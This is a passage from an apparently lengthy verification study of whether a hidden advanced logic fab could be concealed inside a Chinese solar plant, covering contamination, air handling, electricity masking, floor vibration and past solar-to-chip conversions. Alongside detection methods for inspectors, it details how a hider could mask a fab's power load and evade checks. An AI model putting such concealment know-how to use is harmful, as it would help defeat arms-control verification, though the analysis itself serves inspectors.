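Transistors of this class typically switch at around 0.2 to 0.4 volts, so a shift of 0.046 volts is serious. With 10¹⁰ ions, the shift is only about half a millivolt. Solar makers can use sodium hydroxide freely because their cells have no gate and rinsing removes most of the sodium.

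Copper is dangerous because it moves easily through silicon. At 400 °C it can diffuse through a 775-micrometer chip wafer in about seven minutes. But logic fabs use copper too, for their wiring. They form the transistors first, put barrier layers around the copper, and reserve certain machines and carriers for wafers with copper on them. Solar companies also add metal last, after the hot furnace steps. Both industries therefore have long experience of keeping metals in one part of a factory.

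This experience suggests that a separate hall would prevent most of the contamination. At room temperature, these metals travel mainly on dust, liquids, tools, wafers and people's hands and clothes. A hider could stop nearly all of this spread with separate air handling, water pipes, changing rooms and equipment. TCL Zhonghuan has solar and chip-wafer plants in the same cities, though making wafers does not involve building transistors.

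The need for separation rules out some of the simplest ways to use a solar plant. Chip wafers would face a high risk of contamination in the cell line's furnaces and baths, even if those machines were precise enough. Staff could not move freely between the two halls. The solar plant could still provide its building shell and operating cover, but the fab would need its own equipment for nearly everything inside its hall.

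Building that hall beside a running cell line could also disrupt solar production. Gale reports that Spire's customers sometimes had to wait days for metal dust to clear, and production fell sharply in the meantime. Spire advised them to seal off even small jobs, such as replacing drywall, and to draw the dusty air out of the building. A careful builder could follow this advice. Otherwise, the plant's records might show an unexplained drop in cell efficiency, but a verifier could not tell whether the hall or an ordinary renovation had caused it.

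### Signs of added air handling

The cleanest chip cleanrooms need much more airflow than an ISO 8 hall, but most of the extra air recirculates indoors. In these cleanrooms, filters cover the whole ceiling and air flows steadily down through a perforated floor. At a typical air speed of 0.4 meters per second, a 1,000-square-meter room needs 1.44 million cubic meters of air an hour. An ISO 8 hall with the same area, a 4-meter ceiling and 20 air changes an hour needs 80,000, or one-eighteenth as much. The extra fans use a lot of electricity, but they can fit inside the ceiling.

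A satellite could see only the equipment that connects the hall to the outside: fresh-air units, exhaust stacks and cooling towers. The hall needs fresh air to replace its exhaust and to hold its pressure slightly above that of the surrounding rooms, which keeps dirty air out. Solar cell plants already have much of this equipment on their roofs. *光伏电池厂房工艺排风系统设计与安装*, an article on their exhaust design, describes separate systems for heat, acids and alkalis, organic vapors, and silane. A few more units could mean a fab, but also a new cell line or stricter pollution rules.

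Air handling takes up a lot of space inside a chip plant. Kiel University's *Cleanrooms* shows a cross-section of a very clean plant, where the room people work in is only a small part of the building. Much of the rest moves the air and keeps its temperature and humidity steady. If this equipment fits in an existing building, the walls and roof would hide it from a satellite.

Purchase records could be more useful than images. A common ceiling unit that combines a fan and a filter covers about 0.7 square meters, so a 1,000-square-meter room needs about 1,400 for a full ceiling, or about 350 if sealed wafer carriers are used and only a quarter of the ceiling needs units. Solar plants also buy these units, usually with high-efficiency (HEPA) filters. Orders for ultra-low-penetration (ULPA) filters would be more unusual. The electronics code, in the English version from Standards of China (2008),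 requires HEPA filters to stop more than 99.95% of the particles that get through most easily and ULPA filters to stop more than 99.9995%, so a ULPA filter can let through about a hundredth as many. Large orders for chemical filters would be even more unusual, since solar processes have no acid-based resist to protect.

An inspector in the building could use a handheld particle counter to detect, within a few minutes, a room that is far too clean for solar cells. A reading in the solar range would not rule out a chip fab, because a fab that relies on sealed carriers has to keep the air cleanest inside the machines' enclosures. The inspector would still need to look for docking ports on the machines, an overhead track, and a separate yellow-lit bay, and could also use the counter to measure the air inside an enclosure.

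Traces of metal might also reveal chip fabrication. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces at nuclear sites to look for traces of uranium, and inspectors at a solar plant could wipe exhaust ducts or sample wastewater sludge for hafnium and tantalum. Advanced chips commonly contain both, hafnium in the gate insulator and tantalum in the barriers around the copper, while silicon solar cells normally contain neither. The method would need testing at known factories first, partly because tantalum is also common in ordinary electronic parts. It could help when inspectors are not allowed into a hall, because drains and ducts could carry traces out.

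## Electricity: how much a solar plant could mask

Verifiers who cannot enter a solar plant may still learn how much electricity it uses. The reference hidden fab would run day and night and use about as much electricity as tens of thousands of Chinese homes, which would be hard to explain at a warehouse or an office park. That load could be easier to explain at a solar plant, because the plant already uses a lot of power and the meter at its gate records only the total.

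### Electricity use in solar manufacturing

The industry roadmap by 刘 and colleagues gives the average electricity use at each stage in China in 2024. The government's voluntary guidelines, *光伏制造行业规范条件（2024年本）*, set upper limits for the same stages.

| Stage | Average in 2024 | Ceiling for existing plants | Ceiling for new plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon, per kg | 54.5 kWh | 60 kWh | 53 kWh |
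| Pulling and squaring ingots, per kg | 22.3 kWh | 26 kWh | 23 kWh |
| Slicing, per million wafers | 79,000 kWh | 100,000 kWh | 80,000 kWh |
| TOPCon cells, per MW | 52,000 kWh | 70,000 kWh | 70,000 kWh |
| TOPCon modules, per MW | 13,100 kWh | 25,000 kWh | 25,000 kWh |

Making polysilicon uses the most electricity. In the Siemens process, an electric current keeps the silicon rods at around 1,100 °C for several days, and this step uses 41.5 of the 54.5 kWh. Fluidized-bed reactors, which make granules, use 55–68% less electricity per kilogram, according to 刘 and colleagues, but about three times as much purchased steam.

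A cell line's electricity use depends on the cell design. The same roadmap lists 43,000 kWh per megawatt for PERC cells, 44,000 for heterojunction cells and 64,000 for back-contact cells. Back-contact lines use the most because they have more steps and rely more on lasers.

### Electricity use in a logic fab

A logic fab uses much more electricity per wafer than a solar plant does. Many of its hundreds of steps need a vacuum, a plasma or a precisely controlled temperature, so pumps and chillers run constantly. The building also uses electricity to supply clean air, very pure water and cooling.

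Estimates of the electricity used per 300 mm wafer of the 7-nanometer class generally fall between 1,000 and 2,000 kWh. Fabs with EUV scanners tend toward the upper end, since an EUV light source turns very little of its electricity into usable light. The calculations here assume 1,400 kWh, which is probably a little high for a large fab without EUV. That is more than 600 times the electricity used for a 210 mm solar cell, which takes about 2.2 kWh from making the polysilicon to printing the contacts.

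A small fab uses more electricity per wafer than a large one because its machines stand idle more often, and many chip tools draw more than half their normal power while idle. The air handling also has to run at all times. No published figure fits exactly this kind of fab, so it is safer to consider two cases, 1,400 kWh per wafer and roughly double that.

### Four loads compared

A plant's average load is its yearly electricity use divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. For a polysilicon plant that makes 100,000 tonnes a year, this is

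100,000,000 kg × 54.5 kWh per kg ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 622 MW

An ingot plant that supplies 20 GW of cells a year makes 34.4 million kilograms of squared ingot, at the 1.72 grams per watt worked out earlier. Its pullers and squaring saws use

34,400,000 kg × 22.3 kWh per kg ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 88 MW

Slicing the ingots into 182 mm wafers, at about 8.4 watts per wafer, adds another 21 MW.

A 10 GW TOPCon cell plant uses

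10,000 MW × 52,000 kWh per MW ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 59 MW

and the reference hidden fab, with 60,000 wafers a year, uses

60,000 wafers × 1,400 kWh per wafer ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 9.6 MW

In the less favorable case, the fab's load is about 20 MW. The table shows how much the fab would add to each solar plant's load. It also includes the smaller cell plant that Han's Laser planned in Zhangjiagang, assuming average efficiency, and a module factory.

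| Solar plant at full output | Average load | Increase from a 9.6 MW fab | Increase from a 20 MW fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tonnes of polysilicon | 622 MW | 1.5% | 3% |
| 20 GW of ingots and wafers | 109 MW | 9% | 18% |
| 10 GW of TOPCon cells | 59 MW | 16% | 34% |
| 3.8 GW of TOPCon cells | 23 MW | 42% | 89% |
| 10 GW of modules | 15 MW | 64% | 133% |

A solar plant's total electricity demand is therefore the best cover it offers for a fab. Its silicon has the wrong shape and its furnaces lack the precision chipmaking needs, but electricity is the same whichever machine uses it. The plant also already has a substation and a power line, whereas a fab built elsewhere would need a new grid connection, which takes time, requires permits and may show up in satellite images.

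A verifier needs electricity records for individual sites, because regional or national statistics would be useless for finding the fab. IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar program, puts China's total electricity use in 2025 at 10.4 trillion kWh, of which the fab's 84 million kWh would be less than a thousandth of a percent. Even the solar manufacturing industry uses far too much electricity for the fab to stand out in its total. Output and efficiency figures from 刘 and colleagues imply that the industry used roughly 170 billion kWh in 2024, about 2,000 times as much as the fab would.

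### Checking power against output

With site records, a verifier can divide the plant's electricity use by its declared output and compare the result with the industry average. Wasil and colleagues mention that economists have similarly used gaps between China's electricity consumption and its reported growth to argue that the government exaggerated GDP. They warn that a verifier with only coarse energy readings may catch only large violations.

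A hidden fab raises the solar plant's apparent electricity use per unit. If the plant is otherwise average, the 9.6 MW fab has these effects:

| Solar plant | Normal use | Apparent use with the fab | Ceiling for existing plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tonnes of polysilicon | 54.5 kWh/kg | 55.3 kWh/kg | 60 kWh/kg |
| 20 GW of ingots | 22.3 kWh/kg | 24.7 kWh/kg | 26 kWh/kg |
| 10 GW of TOPCon cells | 52,000 kWh/MW | 60,400 kWh/MW | 70,000 kWh/MW |
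| 3.8 GW of TOPCon cells | 52,000 kWh/MW | 74,100 kWh/MW | 70,000 kWh/MW |

Only the smallest plant exceeds the ceiling. An average TOPCon plant could add the fab's electricity use to its own and stay within the guidelines if it made more than about 4.7 GW of cells a year, or 9.7 GW if the fab used 20 MW. The ingot plant would meet the limit for existing plants but not the stricter limit for new ones.

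Most plants could be well below the ceilings, so the ceilings don't show how much real plants differ. But several ordinary differences in electricity use are larger than the fab's load. 刘 and colleagues say that total electricity use varies between polysilicon makers because their processes differ. At a 100,000-tonne plant, a 1.5% difference is enough to match the fab's load. Average electricity use for polysilicon fell by 4.4% in 2024, which equals nearly 30 MW at a plant of that size. At a 10 GW cell plant, switching from TOPCon to back-contact cells would add about 14 MW if both lines were average.

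Outdated benchmarks would let a plant hide even more electricity use. The previous guidelines, *光伏制造行业规范条件（2021年本）*, allowed existing polysilicon plants 80 kWh per kilogram. Under that limit, an average 100,000-tonne plant today would have 290 MW to spare, enough for 30 hidden fabs. Zhang Weijia's article in a Chinese electronics newspaper, 张维佳 (2026), *光伏业“十五五”求变*, reports that electricity use in polysilicon production fell by 21% over the five years to 2025. A verifier would therefore need new benchmarks every year or two.

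Low output distorts the comparison further. Part of a plant's load, such as air handling and furnaces on standby, hardly changes with production. We can write the load as

P = F + vQ

where F is the fixed load, Q is the output and v is the extra power needed per unit of output. Suppose that 30% of a full cell plant's load is fixed. At half output, its electricity use per megawatt of cells rises from 52,000 to 67,600 kWh. A half-empty plant with nothing to hide would then look worse than a full 10 GW plant with a hidden fab, at 60,400 kWh.

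S&P's Chinese ratings company reports in *光伏“反内卷”下的深度调整，谁能在寒冬活下来？* (2025) that solar manufacturers generally run at 40–70% of capacity. A yearly average from one of these plants would be of little help in detecting hidden production.

Monthly data would be much more useful, because a verifier could plot a plant's load against its output over many months and estimate F, the load that would remain at zero output. In the example of the 10 GW cell plant, adding the fab raises F from about 18 MW to 27 MW, an increase of more than half, but raises the total load by only 16%. The equipment list would help the verifier judge what F should be, and older bills could show whether F jumped in a particular month. A new solar line could also cause a jump, but it should raise the plant's capacity or change its product.

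A hider could try to explain the extra electricity use by exaggerating the solar plant's output. To account for 9.6 MW, a TOPCon plant would have to claim about 190 million cells (1.6 GW) a year that it never made. Those cells would need wafers, customers and more than 16 tonnes of silver paste, at the average of 86 milligrams per cell that 刘 and colleagues report. An auditor who compared electricity, purchases and sales would have a good chance of noticing the discrepancy.

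### What the meters cover

A site may use more electricity than its cell and module output explains, even when the company is honest. The average electricity figures for cells and modules exclude offices and living quarters, but the site's meter may include both. Some sites also have other factories. Han's Laser planned its cell plant on a 19-hectare site where, according to 大族激光, it was already building a factory for laser machines and other equipment. A verifier who compared that whole site's electricity use with its cell output would find an excess with an innocent cause.

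The grid meter misses electricity from power plants on the site, so it can understate how much a factory uses. Under China's 2024 guidelines, new solar manufacturing projects should not build their own coal power plants. The 2021 edition applied this rule only to the regions around Beijing, the Yangtze delta and the Pearl River delta, so some older factories elsewhere may have one. Rooftop solar panels matter less, because a 100,000-square-meter roof covered with them might supply 2 or 3 MW on average, and nothing at night.

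Meters inside the plant are more informative, because the hidden fab would use 9% of the power at a 20 GW ingot and wafer plant but might double the load on the chillers. The standard for green solar wafer factories by 邓 and colleagues requires separate metering of lighting, chillers, boilers and cooling towers, as well as metering of airflow and pressure in air-handling equipment. It also awards extra points for an energy management center. A certified factory should therefore have records of where its electricity goes.

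These internal records are easier to falsify than the grid operator's because the company controls them. A verifier could check whether the internal meters add up to the grid operator's total, apart from small losses. If they fall 10 MW short, someone should be able to identify the cable that carries the rest.

Carbon reports offer a weaker check. 邓 and colleagues calculate emissions per wafer by multiplying electricity use by the average emissions of the regional grid. A company that publishes such figures thus reveals how much electricity it claims to use, which a verifier could compare with the bill. If the company left the fab out of its carbon report, the report and the bill would disagree.

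### When the solar line stops

A logic fab always has wafers partway through production, so it cannot easily stop when the solar plant does. Operators could hold the wafers in their sealed carriers, but pumps, chillers and fans would have to keep running, so this might cut the fab's load by less than half.

A cell plant can shut down for a holiday, for maintenance or because prices are too low. Suppose the 10 GW plant's load normally falls to 3 MW when it is shut. With the fab still running, the site would use nearly 13 MW, four times as much as expected. The fab adds 16% to the load of a busy plant, but during a shutdown it would account for most of the site's electricity use.

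A verifier can rule out a continuously running fab using one number for each site, its lowest hourly load, because the fab cannot use more power than that. If a plant's load ever drops to 2 MW, it cannot contain a running 9.6 MW fab, as long as the verifier can confirm that no generator or second power line serves the site. Many solar plants now run well below capacity or stand idle, so this test could rule out a large number of them.

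A minimum load above 10 MW proves much less, because it could come from a solar plant that never fully shuts down. This is normal for large polysilicon plants, where operators often keep distillation columns and other chemical equipment running between production campaigns. If standby power is 5% of the normal load, a 100,000-tonne plant still uses about 31 MW, and the fab would add less than a third to that. Polysilicon makers in Sichuan and Yunnan often cut production in the dry season, when hydropower is scarcer and more expensive, so a verifier could check several years of seasonal lows.

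To avoid this kind of exposure, a hider would have to keep the solar line running and bear the expense of doing so. When most manufacturers are losing money, a plant that never slowed down while its competitors did might also attract attention.

### Hourly profile, power quality and backup

Hourly electricity data does little to distinguish a solar plant from a logic fab while both are running. Both normally operate around the clock. Individual solar machines draw varying amounts of power: a polysilicon reactor's draw changes as its rods thicken, a crystal puller uses more while melting silicon than while growing the crystal, and a wire saw stops between cuts. But a large plant has many machines at different stages, so its total load is fairly smooth. A fab's load is usually even smoother and would appear as a constant addition to the solar plant's load.

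Scher and Thiergart consider a similar problem in data centers. They judge that a verifier would probably find it difficult to classify what AI chips are doing from measures such as power use when a state is trying to deceive it. They think access to the code would help, partly because the verifier could match known activities to readings. Inspectors could build a similar reference for factories by recording the loads of declared fabs and ordinary solar plants. But a steady 10 MW load has few recognizable features, so the minimum-load test seems more promising than looking for a pattern.

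The fab's need for stable power is more distinctive. A voltage drop lasting a fraction of a second can stop chip tools and ruin the wafers inside them. Under an industry standard, SEMI F47, chip tools should keep working when the voltage falls to half its normal level for a fifth of a second. Fabs commonly add large battery or flywheel systems to protect sensitive machines, and many have two independent connections to the grid.

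Power failures can also cause serious problems at solar plants. A long outage can freeze the melt in a crystal puller and crack the crucible, or damage a polysilicon maker's rods. Cell plants need backup power for the exhaust fans that remove silane and other dangerous gases. Diesel generators and a second grid connection are therefore weak evidence of chip production. Several megawatts of equipment that corrects very short voltage drops would be much harder to explain at a cell plant, where most machines can tolerate an occasional interruption and spoiled wafers are cheap.

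A large solar plant can also make the power supply worse for a fab. Polysilicon reactors and crystal pullers often use electronic controls that distort the voltage on nearby circuits. A fab next to them would probably need its own transformer, filters and voltage protection. An inspector could ask what that equipment serves, and the grid operator might have approved a separate connection. Satellite images could show a new transformer yard, but not whether it supplied a fab or another solar line.

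### What thermal images could show

Nearly all the electricity a factory uses ends up as heat, but thermal satellite images would be hard to use in place of an electricity meter at a solar plant. The plant already produces heat, and analysts would have to separate out the fab's share. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging especially promising for finding hidden data centers, because computer chips give off so much heat, though they note that a state could put a data center underground or pump its heat into a large body of water.

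The roof reveals little about how much power the machines below are using. Both cell lines and chip cleanrooms are usually kept at a little over 20 °C, and cooling systems carry away the excess heat. The heat that passes through each square meter of roof is about

q = U(T_in − T_out)

where U measures how easily heat passes through the roof and the T terms are the temperatures inside and outside. The machines' power use does not appear in the formula. With a U of 0.4 watts per square meter per degree, 22 °C inside and 0 °C outside,

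q = 0.4 × 22 = 8.8 watts per square meter

On a calm night, this might make the roof about 0.7 °C warmer than the roof of an unheated hall. A solar cell line kept at the same temperature as a fab would warm the roof by the same amount.

Cooling towers are more useful to look at, but they also hide much of the heat. A wet tower cools mainly by evaporating water, so most of the heat leaves in vapor and does little to warm the surfaces a satellite can see. Removing 10 MW this way takes about 15 tonnes of water an hour. A 10 GW TOPCon plant already uses about 630 tonnes an hour, based on figures from 刘 and colleagues, so the fab's cooling water would not stand out in the plant's water use either.

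Resolution is another limit. The thermal pixels of the Landsat satellites, whose images are public, are 100 meters wide, so a 10,000-square-meter hall could fit inside one pixel. Newer commercial satellites can measure much smaller areas, and several images on cold, clear nights could show which halls and cooling towers are warm. But sunlight heats roofs by day, and wind and moisture change their temperature at night, so an image is unlikely to reveal that a plant is using 69 MW instead of 59.

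Thermal images would work best for detecting a fab hidden in a solar building that is supposed to be empty. A warm roof in winter or a working cooling tower would contradict a declared shutdown. The company might say it was heating the building or testing equipment, but a verifier could ask for the electricity records or a visit. At an active solar plant, the same images would show only that the plant was operating. A verifier would need meter data to check power against output, estimate the fixed load or find the lowest hourly load.

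### Which solar plant would mask the most

Polysilicon plants mask the most electricity but look least like chip fabs. They are chemical plants with tall distillation columns, gas pipes and rows of reactors, and they have no wafer-processing lines that would account for a fab's machines. Many are in Qinghai, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Xinjiang, often far from the engineers and suppliers a logic fab needs. They also handle silicon-chlorine compounds that release corrosive hydrogen chloride in moist air.

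Cell plants are the most like a chip fab in their machinery, gases and clean halls, but they can mask the least electricity use of the three main types of solar plant. Ingot and wafer plants rank second on electricity, but their halls are full of pullers and saws, and they have little of the gas supply or exhaust equipment that a fab needs.

An integrated site could combine some of these advantages. A site that made 20 GW of ingots, wafers, cells and modules would use about 260 MW, so the 9.6 MW fab would add less than 4%. Chip equipment would also look less out of place in its cell halls than in a polysilicon plant. S&P's Chinese ratings company describes the leading solar manufacturers as deeply integrated, but a company can own every stage without putting them all on one site.

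On such a site, the total electricity bill would be nearly useless for finding the fab, so a verifier would need readings for each workshop. Each production stage usually has its own transformers, so the fab's load should be compared with that of the workshop supplying its power. If the fab were hidden on the cell workshop's circuits, it would add 8% to a load of about 119 MW. Giving the fab its own circuit would keep the cell workshop's readings normal, but the site would have a steady 10 MW load that no solar workshop could account for.

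## Buildings: whether a solar plant could house a fab

Even if a solar plant could mask a fab's electricity use, its buildings would still have to house the fab. Large solar halls have enough floor area, but a chip fab normally stacks its equipment on several levels and needs a floor that barely vibrates. Companies have converted at least two solar plants into chip plants, though neither makes chips nearly as advanced as a 7-nanometer processor.

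### Halls and stacked floors

A typical solar cell plant is a long, light, steel-framed hall with one or two stories. Its machines stand in rows on a concrete floor, and ducts and pipes run above the ceiling. Ingot halls are taller because a modern crystal puller can be close to 10 meters tall.

The levels of a 300 mm logic fab are arranged so that air can flow down through the cleanroom. Fans push the air into a plenum, the space above the cleanroom ceiling. The air leaves the cleanroom through a perforated raised floor, then passes through holes in a thick concrete slab, called a waffle slab because the ribs on its underside form a grid. The level below, the subfab, contains the pumps, chillers and gas-treatment equipment that serve the machines overhead. Shafts at the sides carry the air back up to the fans.

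The figures below are rough typical values, and individual buildings vary widely.

| | Solar cell hall | 300 mm logic fab |
|---|---|---|
| Working levels | One or two | Three or four |
| Height of building | 8–15 meters | 20–35 meters |
| Clear height around the machines | 4–6 meters | 4–6 meters |
| Floor load | 2 tonnes per square meter or more on the ground, about 1 upstairs | 1–2 tonnes per square meter |
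| Column spacing | 8–12 meters one way, often 20 or more the other | 5–10 meters under the process floor, much wider above it |
| Vibration limit | Usually none beyond ordinary industrial practice | 3–6 micrometers per second near the scanners |

Height is a bigger obstacle than weight, which is not much of a problem, at least on the ground floor, where the soil supports the slab. Even a compact fab needs about 14 meters of height: 3 for the plenum, 4.5 for the cleanroom, 1.5 for the raised floor and slab, and 5 for the subfab. Many cell halls are too low for that. Some ingot halls are tall enough, but the builder would have to add floors.

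A fab could probably work on one level, without the stacked layout. Older chip fabs often placed pumps and pipes in service corridors beside the machines, and sealed wafer carriers reduce how much air has to flow through the room. A fab on one level would take up more of the hall, and its pumps would stand closer to sensitive machines.

The floor area a hidden fab would need can be estimated from the 300 mm fab that the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC) opened in Tongluo in May 2024. Focus Taiwan reported 28,000 square meters of cleanroom, in a facility of more than 110,000 square meters, for an initial 50,000 wafers a month. At that ratio, the reference hidden fab would need 2,800 square meters of cleanroom for its 5,000 wafers a month. But the Tongluo fab makes chips of the 28-nanometer class and older, which need fewer steps, and a small fab uses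 its machines less efficiently. Tripling the figure to allow for both gives about 8,000 square meters of cleanroom, or perhaps 32,000 square meters in total if support areas are in the same proportion as at Tongluo. A large solar site could spare that much space, but it would lose a good deal of solar production.

### How still the floor must be

Engineers rate floors for sensitive equipment with vibration criterion (VC) curves, which Eric Ungar and Colin Gordon developed in the early 1980s. Each curve limits the floor's root-mean-square speed, a kind of average, within any narrow band of frequencies. Each step from VC-A to VC-E halves the limit.

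| Criterion | Limit, in micrometers per second | Smallest detail the equipment handles |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 800 | – |
| Office | 400 | – |
| VC-A | 50 | 8 micrometers |
| VC-B | 25 | 3 micrometers |
| VC-C | 12.5 | 1 micrometer |
| VC-D | 6.25 | 0.3 micrometers |
| VC-E | 3.1 | 0.1 micrometers |

Screen-printed solar fingers are 15 to 20 micrometers wide, so the floor of a cell line does not need to meet even VC-A, the loosest of the VC vibration limits. Chipmakers usually ask for the stricter VC-D or VC-E where the lithography scanners stand.

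To convert a speed into a distance, we can use

A = v/(2πf)

where A is the size of the movement, v its speed and f the number of vibrations per second. At 10 vibrations per second, a VC-D floor moves

6.25 ÷ (2π × 10) ≈ 0.1 micrometers

while a floor at the workshop limit moves about 13 micrometers. Even 0.1 micrometers is many times a scanner's overlay error. The scanner can tolerate it because its mounts cancel most of the movement, and because only motion between the mask, lens and wafer blurs the image. Those mounts are not designed for a workshop floor.

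Column spacing matters because long spans bend easily. For a simple beam resting on two supports, the stiffness at the center is

k = 48EI/L³

where L is the distance between the supports, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape and depth of the beam. Halving L makes the beam eight times as stiff. Chip fabs therefore put many columns under the process floor, which would get in the way of the long conveyors and loading robots in a solar hall. An upstairs floor in a solar plant is likely to be a poor place for a scanner. A ground slab is much better, and the builder could give each scanner its own deep foundation. With so few scanners, this work would affect only a small part of the hall.

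The solar line's vacuum pumps, exhaust fans and delivery trucks would cause vibration all day. Moving the scanners farther away or mounting the pumps on springs would help, but a hider could not switch the pumps off, because the line's normal activity would provide the operating cover.

### What Chinese building codes require

Chinese codes suggest that designers of crystalline-silicon plants pay less attention to vibration than designers of other clean factories. The table of contents of the solar cell code, *GB 50704-2011 硅太阳能电池工厂设计规范*, has no heading on vibration. The code for thin-film solar plants, *GB 51370-2019 薄膜太阳能电池工厂设计标准*, has a section on micro-vibration in its chapter on structures. So does the general cleanroom code, *GB 50073-2013 洁净厂房设计规范*, in its chapter on overall design.

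The lack of a vibration heading in the solar code is weak evidence about any particular building. A clause under another heading could deal with vibration, and the solar code cites the general cleanroom code, so a designer might apply that code's vibration section. Some companies also build to a higher standard than the code requires. The contrast with thin-film plants is more useful. Their code covers vibration, probably because these plants coat large sheets of glass and cut fine lines across them with lasers. A thin-film plant may therefore have a better floor for chipmaking than a crystalline-silicon plant.

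China also has a separate vibration code for the whole electronics industry, *GB 51076-2015 电子工业防微振工程技术规范* (2014). It covers permitted vibration for precision equipment, distances from vibration sources, structural design, isolation mounts, and testing of the finished work. A chip project that follows it would produce survey reports and acceptance test records, which would be unusual in a solar cell plant's files. A verifier could ask the surveying company about them.

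An inspector could also measure floor vibration. A reading at VC-D or VC-E would be weak evidence of scanners, because a thick ground slab in a quiet building can reach VC-D without any special design. Higher vibration in the only room large enough for scanners would be better evidence that the room contains none.

### Turning chip fabs into solar plants

There is more research on converting chip fabs into solar plants than on the reverse. Monosoff's *PV facilities* presented work by his employer, the American engineering company CH2M Hill, in November 2008. As chip production moved from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers, the company expected the owners of many older fabs to consider converting them to solar plants.

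CH2M Hill combined the requirements of machines from several major suppliers to define a generic set of tools for a 100 MW solar plant. For each utility and building feature, it then compared what the tools needed with what a generic 200 mm fab could provide, including how far each system could be "turned up" or "turned down" without much work. The tools were for making thin-film panels from amorphous silicon, so the results apply less directly to crystalline cells, although Monosoff argues that the fabs suit both.

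Most systems had to be scaled down. Air handling and contamination control had far more capacity than needed, so the new owner could switch off or sell fans, pumps and chillers. The total power supply was usually more than enough, but the solar machines would stand in different places, so electrical panels and cables would have to be moved. This made electrical work a large part of the conversion cost. Fluoride in the wastewater also needed checking because it might exceed local limits.

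Monosoff estimates that a solar company could save up to 50% of its facility costs and 30–50% of the schedule, compared with building on an empty site. He estimates that a new plant of up to 100 MW takes one to two years to build and costs more than $75 million, so the time saved would be roughly 4 to 12 months. These estimates come from a model, and CH2M Hill had a commercial interest in such projects.

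Converting a fab into a solar plant saves money because the chipmaker has already paid for more than a solar company needs. A solar plant being converted into a fab would already have drains, exhaust ducts, gas stores and permits for many of the right chemicals, but most of its air and water systems would have to be turned up or replaced. Electricity is less likely to fall short, because today's solar plants are far larger than the 100 MW plant in CH2M Hill's model.

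Monosoff also describes upgrading a 200 mm chip fab to 300 mm as expensive, difficult and sometimes impossible, because of limits in the building and its utilities. An ordinary solar hall was not designed for chips at all, so it is likely to be even less suitable. However, he was writing about companies that had to make a profit, and a government might accept a layout that no company would pay for.

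The Swiss solar company Meyer Burger tried to put CH2M Hill's idea into practice. In August 2023 it planned to turn a former Intel fab in Colorado Springs into a plant making 2 GW of solar cells a year (Area Development, *Swiss-Based Meyer Burger Plans Colorado Springs, Colorado, Solar Cell Production Facility*, 2023). The project would have cost about $400 million and started production in late 2024. Meyer Burger dropped it in August 2024 because falling solar prices had made it financially unviable, and its main German and American subsidiaries filed for insolvency the following year. Because the cause was solar prices, the failure is weak evidence about whether the building was suitable.

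### Zhunan: from solar cells to 200 mm chips

DelSolar's former plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, is the closest known precedent for turning a crystalline-silicon solar plant into a chip fab. DelSolar began building it in 2008 and finished in October 2009, at an estimated cost of $280 million including all equipment, according to PV Tech's *NSP sells former DelSolar cell and module plant in Taiwan* (2017). DelSolar merged with Neo Solar Power in 2013. The plant made multicrystalline cells, which use wafers cut from blocks of many small crystals, until Neo Solar Power decided to abandon that technology, according to pv magazine's *Neo Solar Power sells multicrystalline solar cell fab* (2017).

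Neo Solar Power moved its production to other sites and sold the empty plant in July 2017 to Maxchip, a Taiwanese chipmaker, for $41 million, 15% of the original cost. NS Energy reported that the facilities were adequate for the buyer to start production. This probably refers to the building and its utilities, because the solar machines would have been of little use for making chips.

Maxchip began in 2008, when Powerchip turned its 8-inch (200 mm) fab into a separate company, according to SemiMedia. It later renamed itself PSMC and absorbed Powerchip's larger fabs. The Taiwan Stock Exchange's notice of PSMC's listing application, *力晶積成電子製造(股)公司於110年7月30日送件申請股票上市* (2021), therefore dates the company to April 2008. PSMC now has an 8-inch fab in the Zhunan Science Park, Fab 8B, which is very probably the former DelSolar plant.

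The conversion took at most 38 months from the purchase. Taipei Times (2020) listed two 8-inch fabs among PSMC's operations in Taiwan in September 2020, but production could have started much earlier.

Fabs for 200 mm wafers commonly make features between 110 and 350 nanometers wide, and rarely go much below 90. If Fab 8B is typical, its lithography area needs a floor that meets roughly the VC-D vibration limit. That would mean a former crystalline-silicon plant can come close to the limit for advanced scanners, perhaps after structural work. It would not be evidence that the building could hold a 300 mm fab, with its heavier machines and overhead tracks, or support the many more steps of a 7-nanometer process.

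The whole plant cost $41 million, about half the price of an immersion scanner, so a shell like this would help someone hiding a fab more by saving time or providing concealment than by saving money.

### Kunitomi: from solar panels to silicon carbide

The other conversion is at Kunitomi, in southern Japan, on a site that had already changed industries once. Hitachi made plasma screens there before agreeing to transfer the land and buildings to Showa Shell Solar, later called Solar Frontier. Eco-Business' *Solar Frontier opens largest thin-film plant in the world* describes the solar plant as a conversion of the screen factory, but EnergyTrend describes a new three-story plant of 158,000 square meters that took 16 months to build. Both may be partly right, since the site later had 230,000 square meters of floor space, which could have included old and new buildings.

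Solar Frontier made thin-film panels from copper, indium and selenium on glass. It had no crystal pullers, wafer saws or silicon cell lines, so Kunitomi is weaker evidence about crystalline-silicon plants than Zhunan is. The Kunitomi building's three stories and past use for making screens also suggest that it is sturdier than a typical cell hall.

The Japanese chipmaker ROHM agreed to buy the plant in July 2023 and completed the purchase that November, according to Semiconductor Today's *ROHM completes acquisition of Solar Frontier’s Kunitomi Plant* (2023). ROHM wanted it for silicon carbide, a material used in devices that switch high voltages, such as those in electric cars. It kept the land and buildings, and leased part of them back to Solar Frontier for offices. According to Miyazaki Prefecture's outline of the project, the planned investment is about 300 billion yen ($2 billion), and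 work started in November 2023.

The factory appealed to ROHM mainly because it saved time. The company's head of power devices said in ELEKTRONIK PRAXIS's *ROHM’s Power Semiconductor Strategy “Winning with SiC”* (2024) that buying it would bring products to market about two years sooner than building a new one. He also liked having a large building in advance, because ROHM could then add machines as demand grew. Both advantages would appeal to someone planning a hidden fab.

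Chiang and Li reported in *Japan's chip buildout stalls as new fabs sit idle* that trial production began in November 2024, a year after the purchase. It probably involved raw wafers. A plan that Japan's economy ministry approved for subsidies in December 2023 called for silicon carbide wafers from January 2025 but finished power devices only from April 2026, 29 months after the purchase. In October 2025, ROHM still gave 2026 as the start of device production in a presentation to a government working group.

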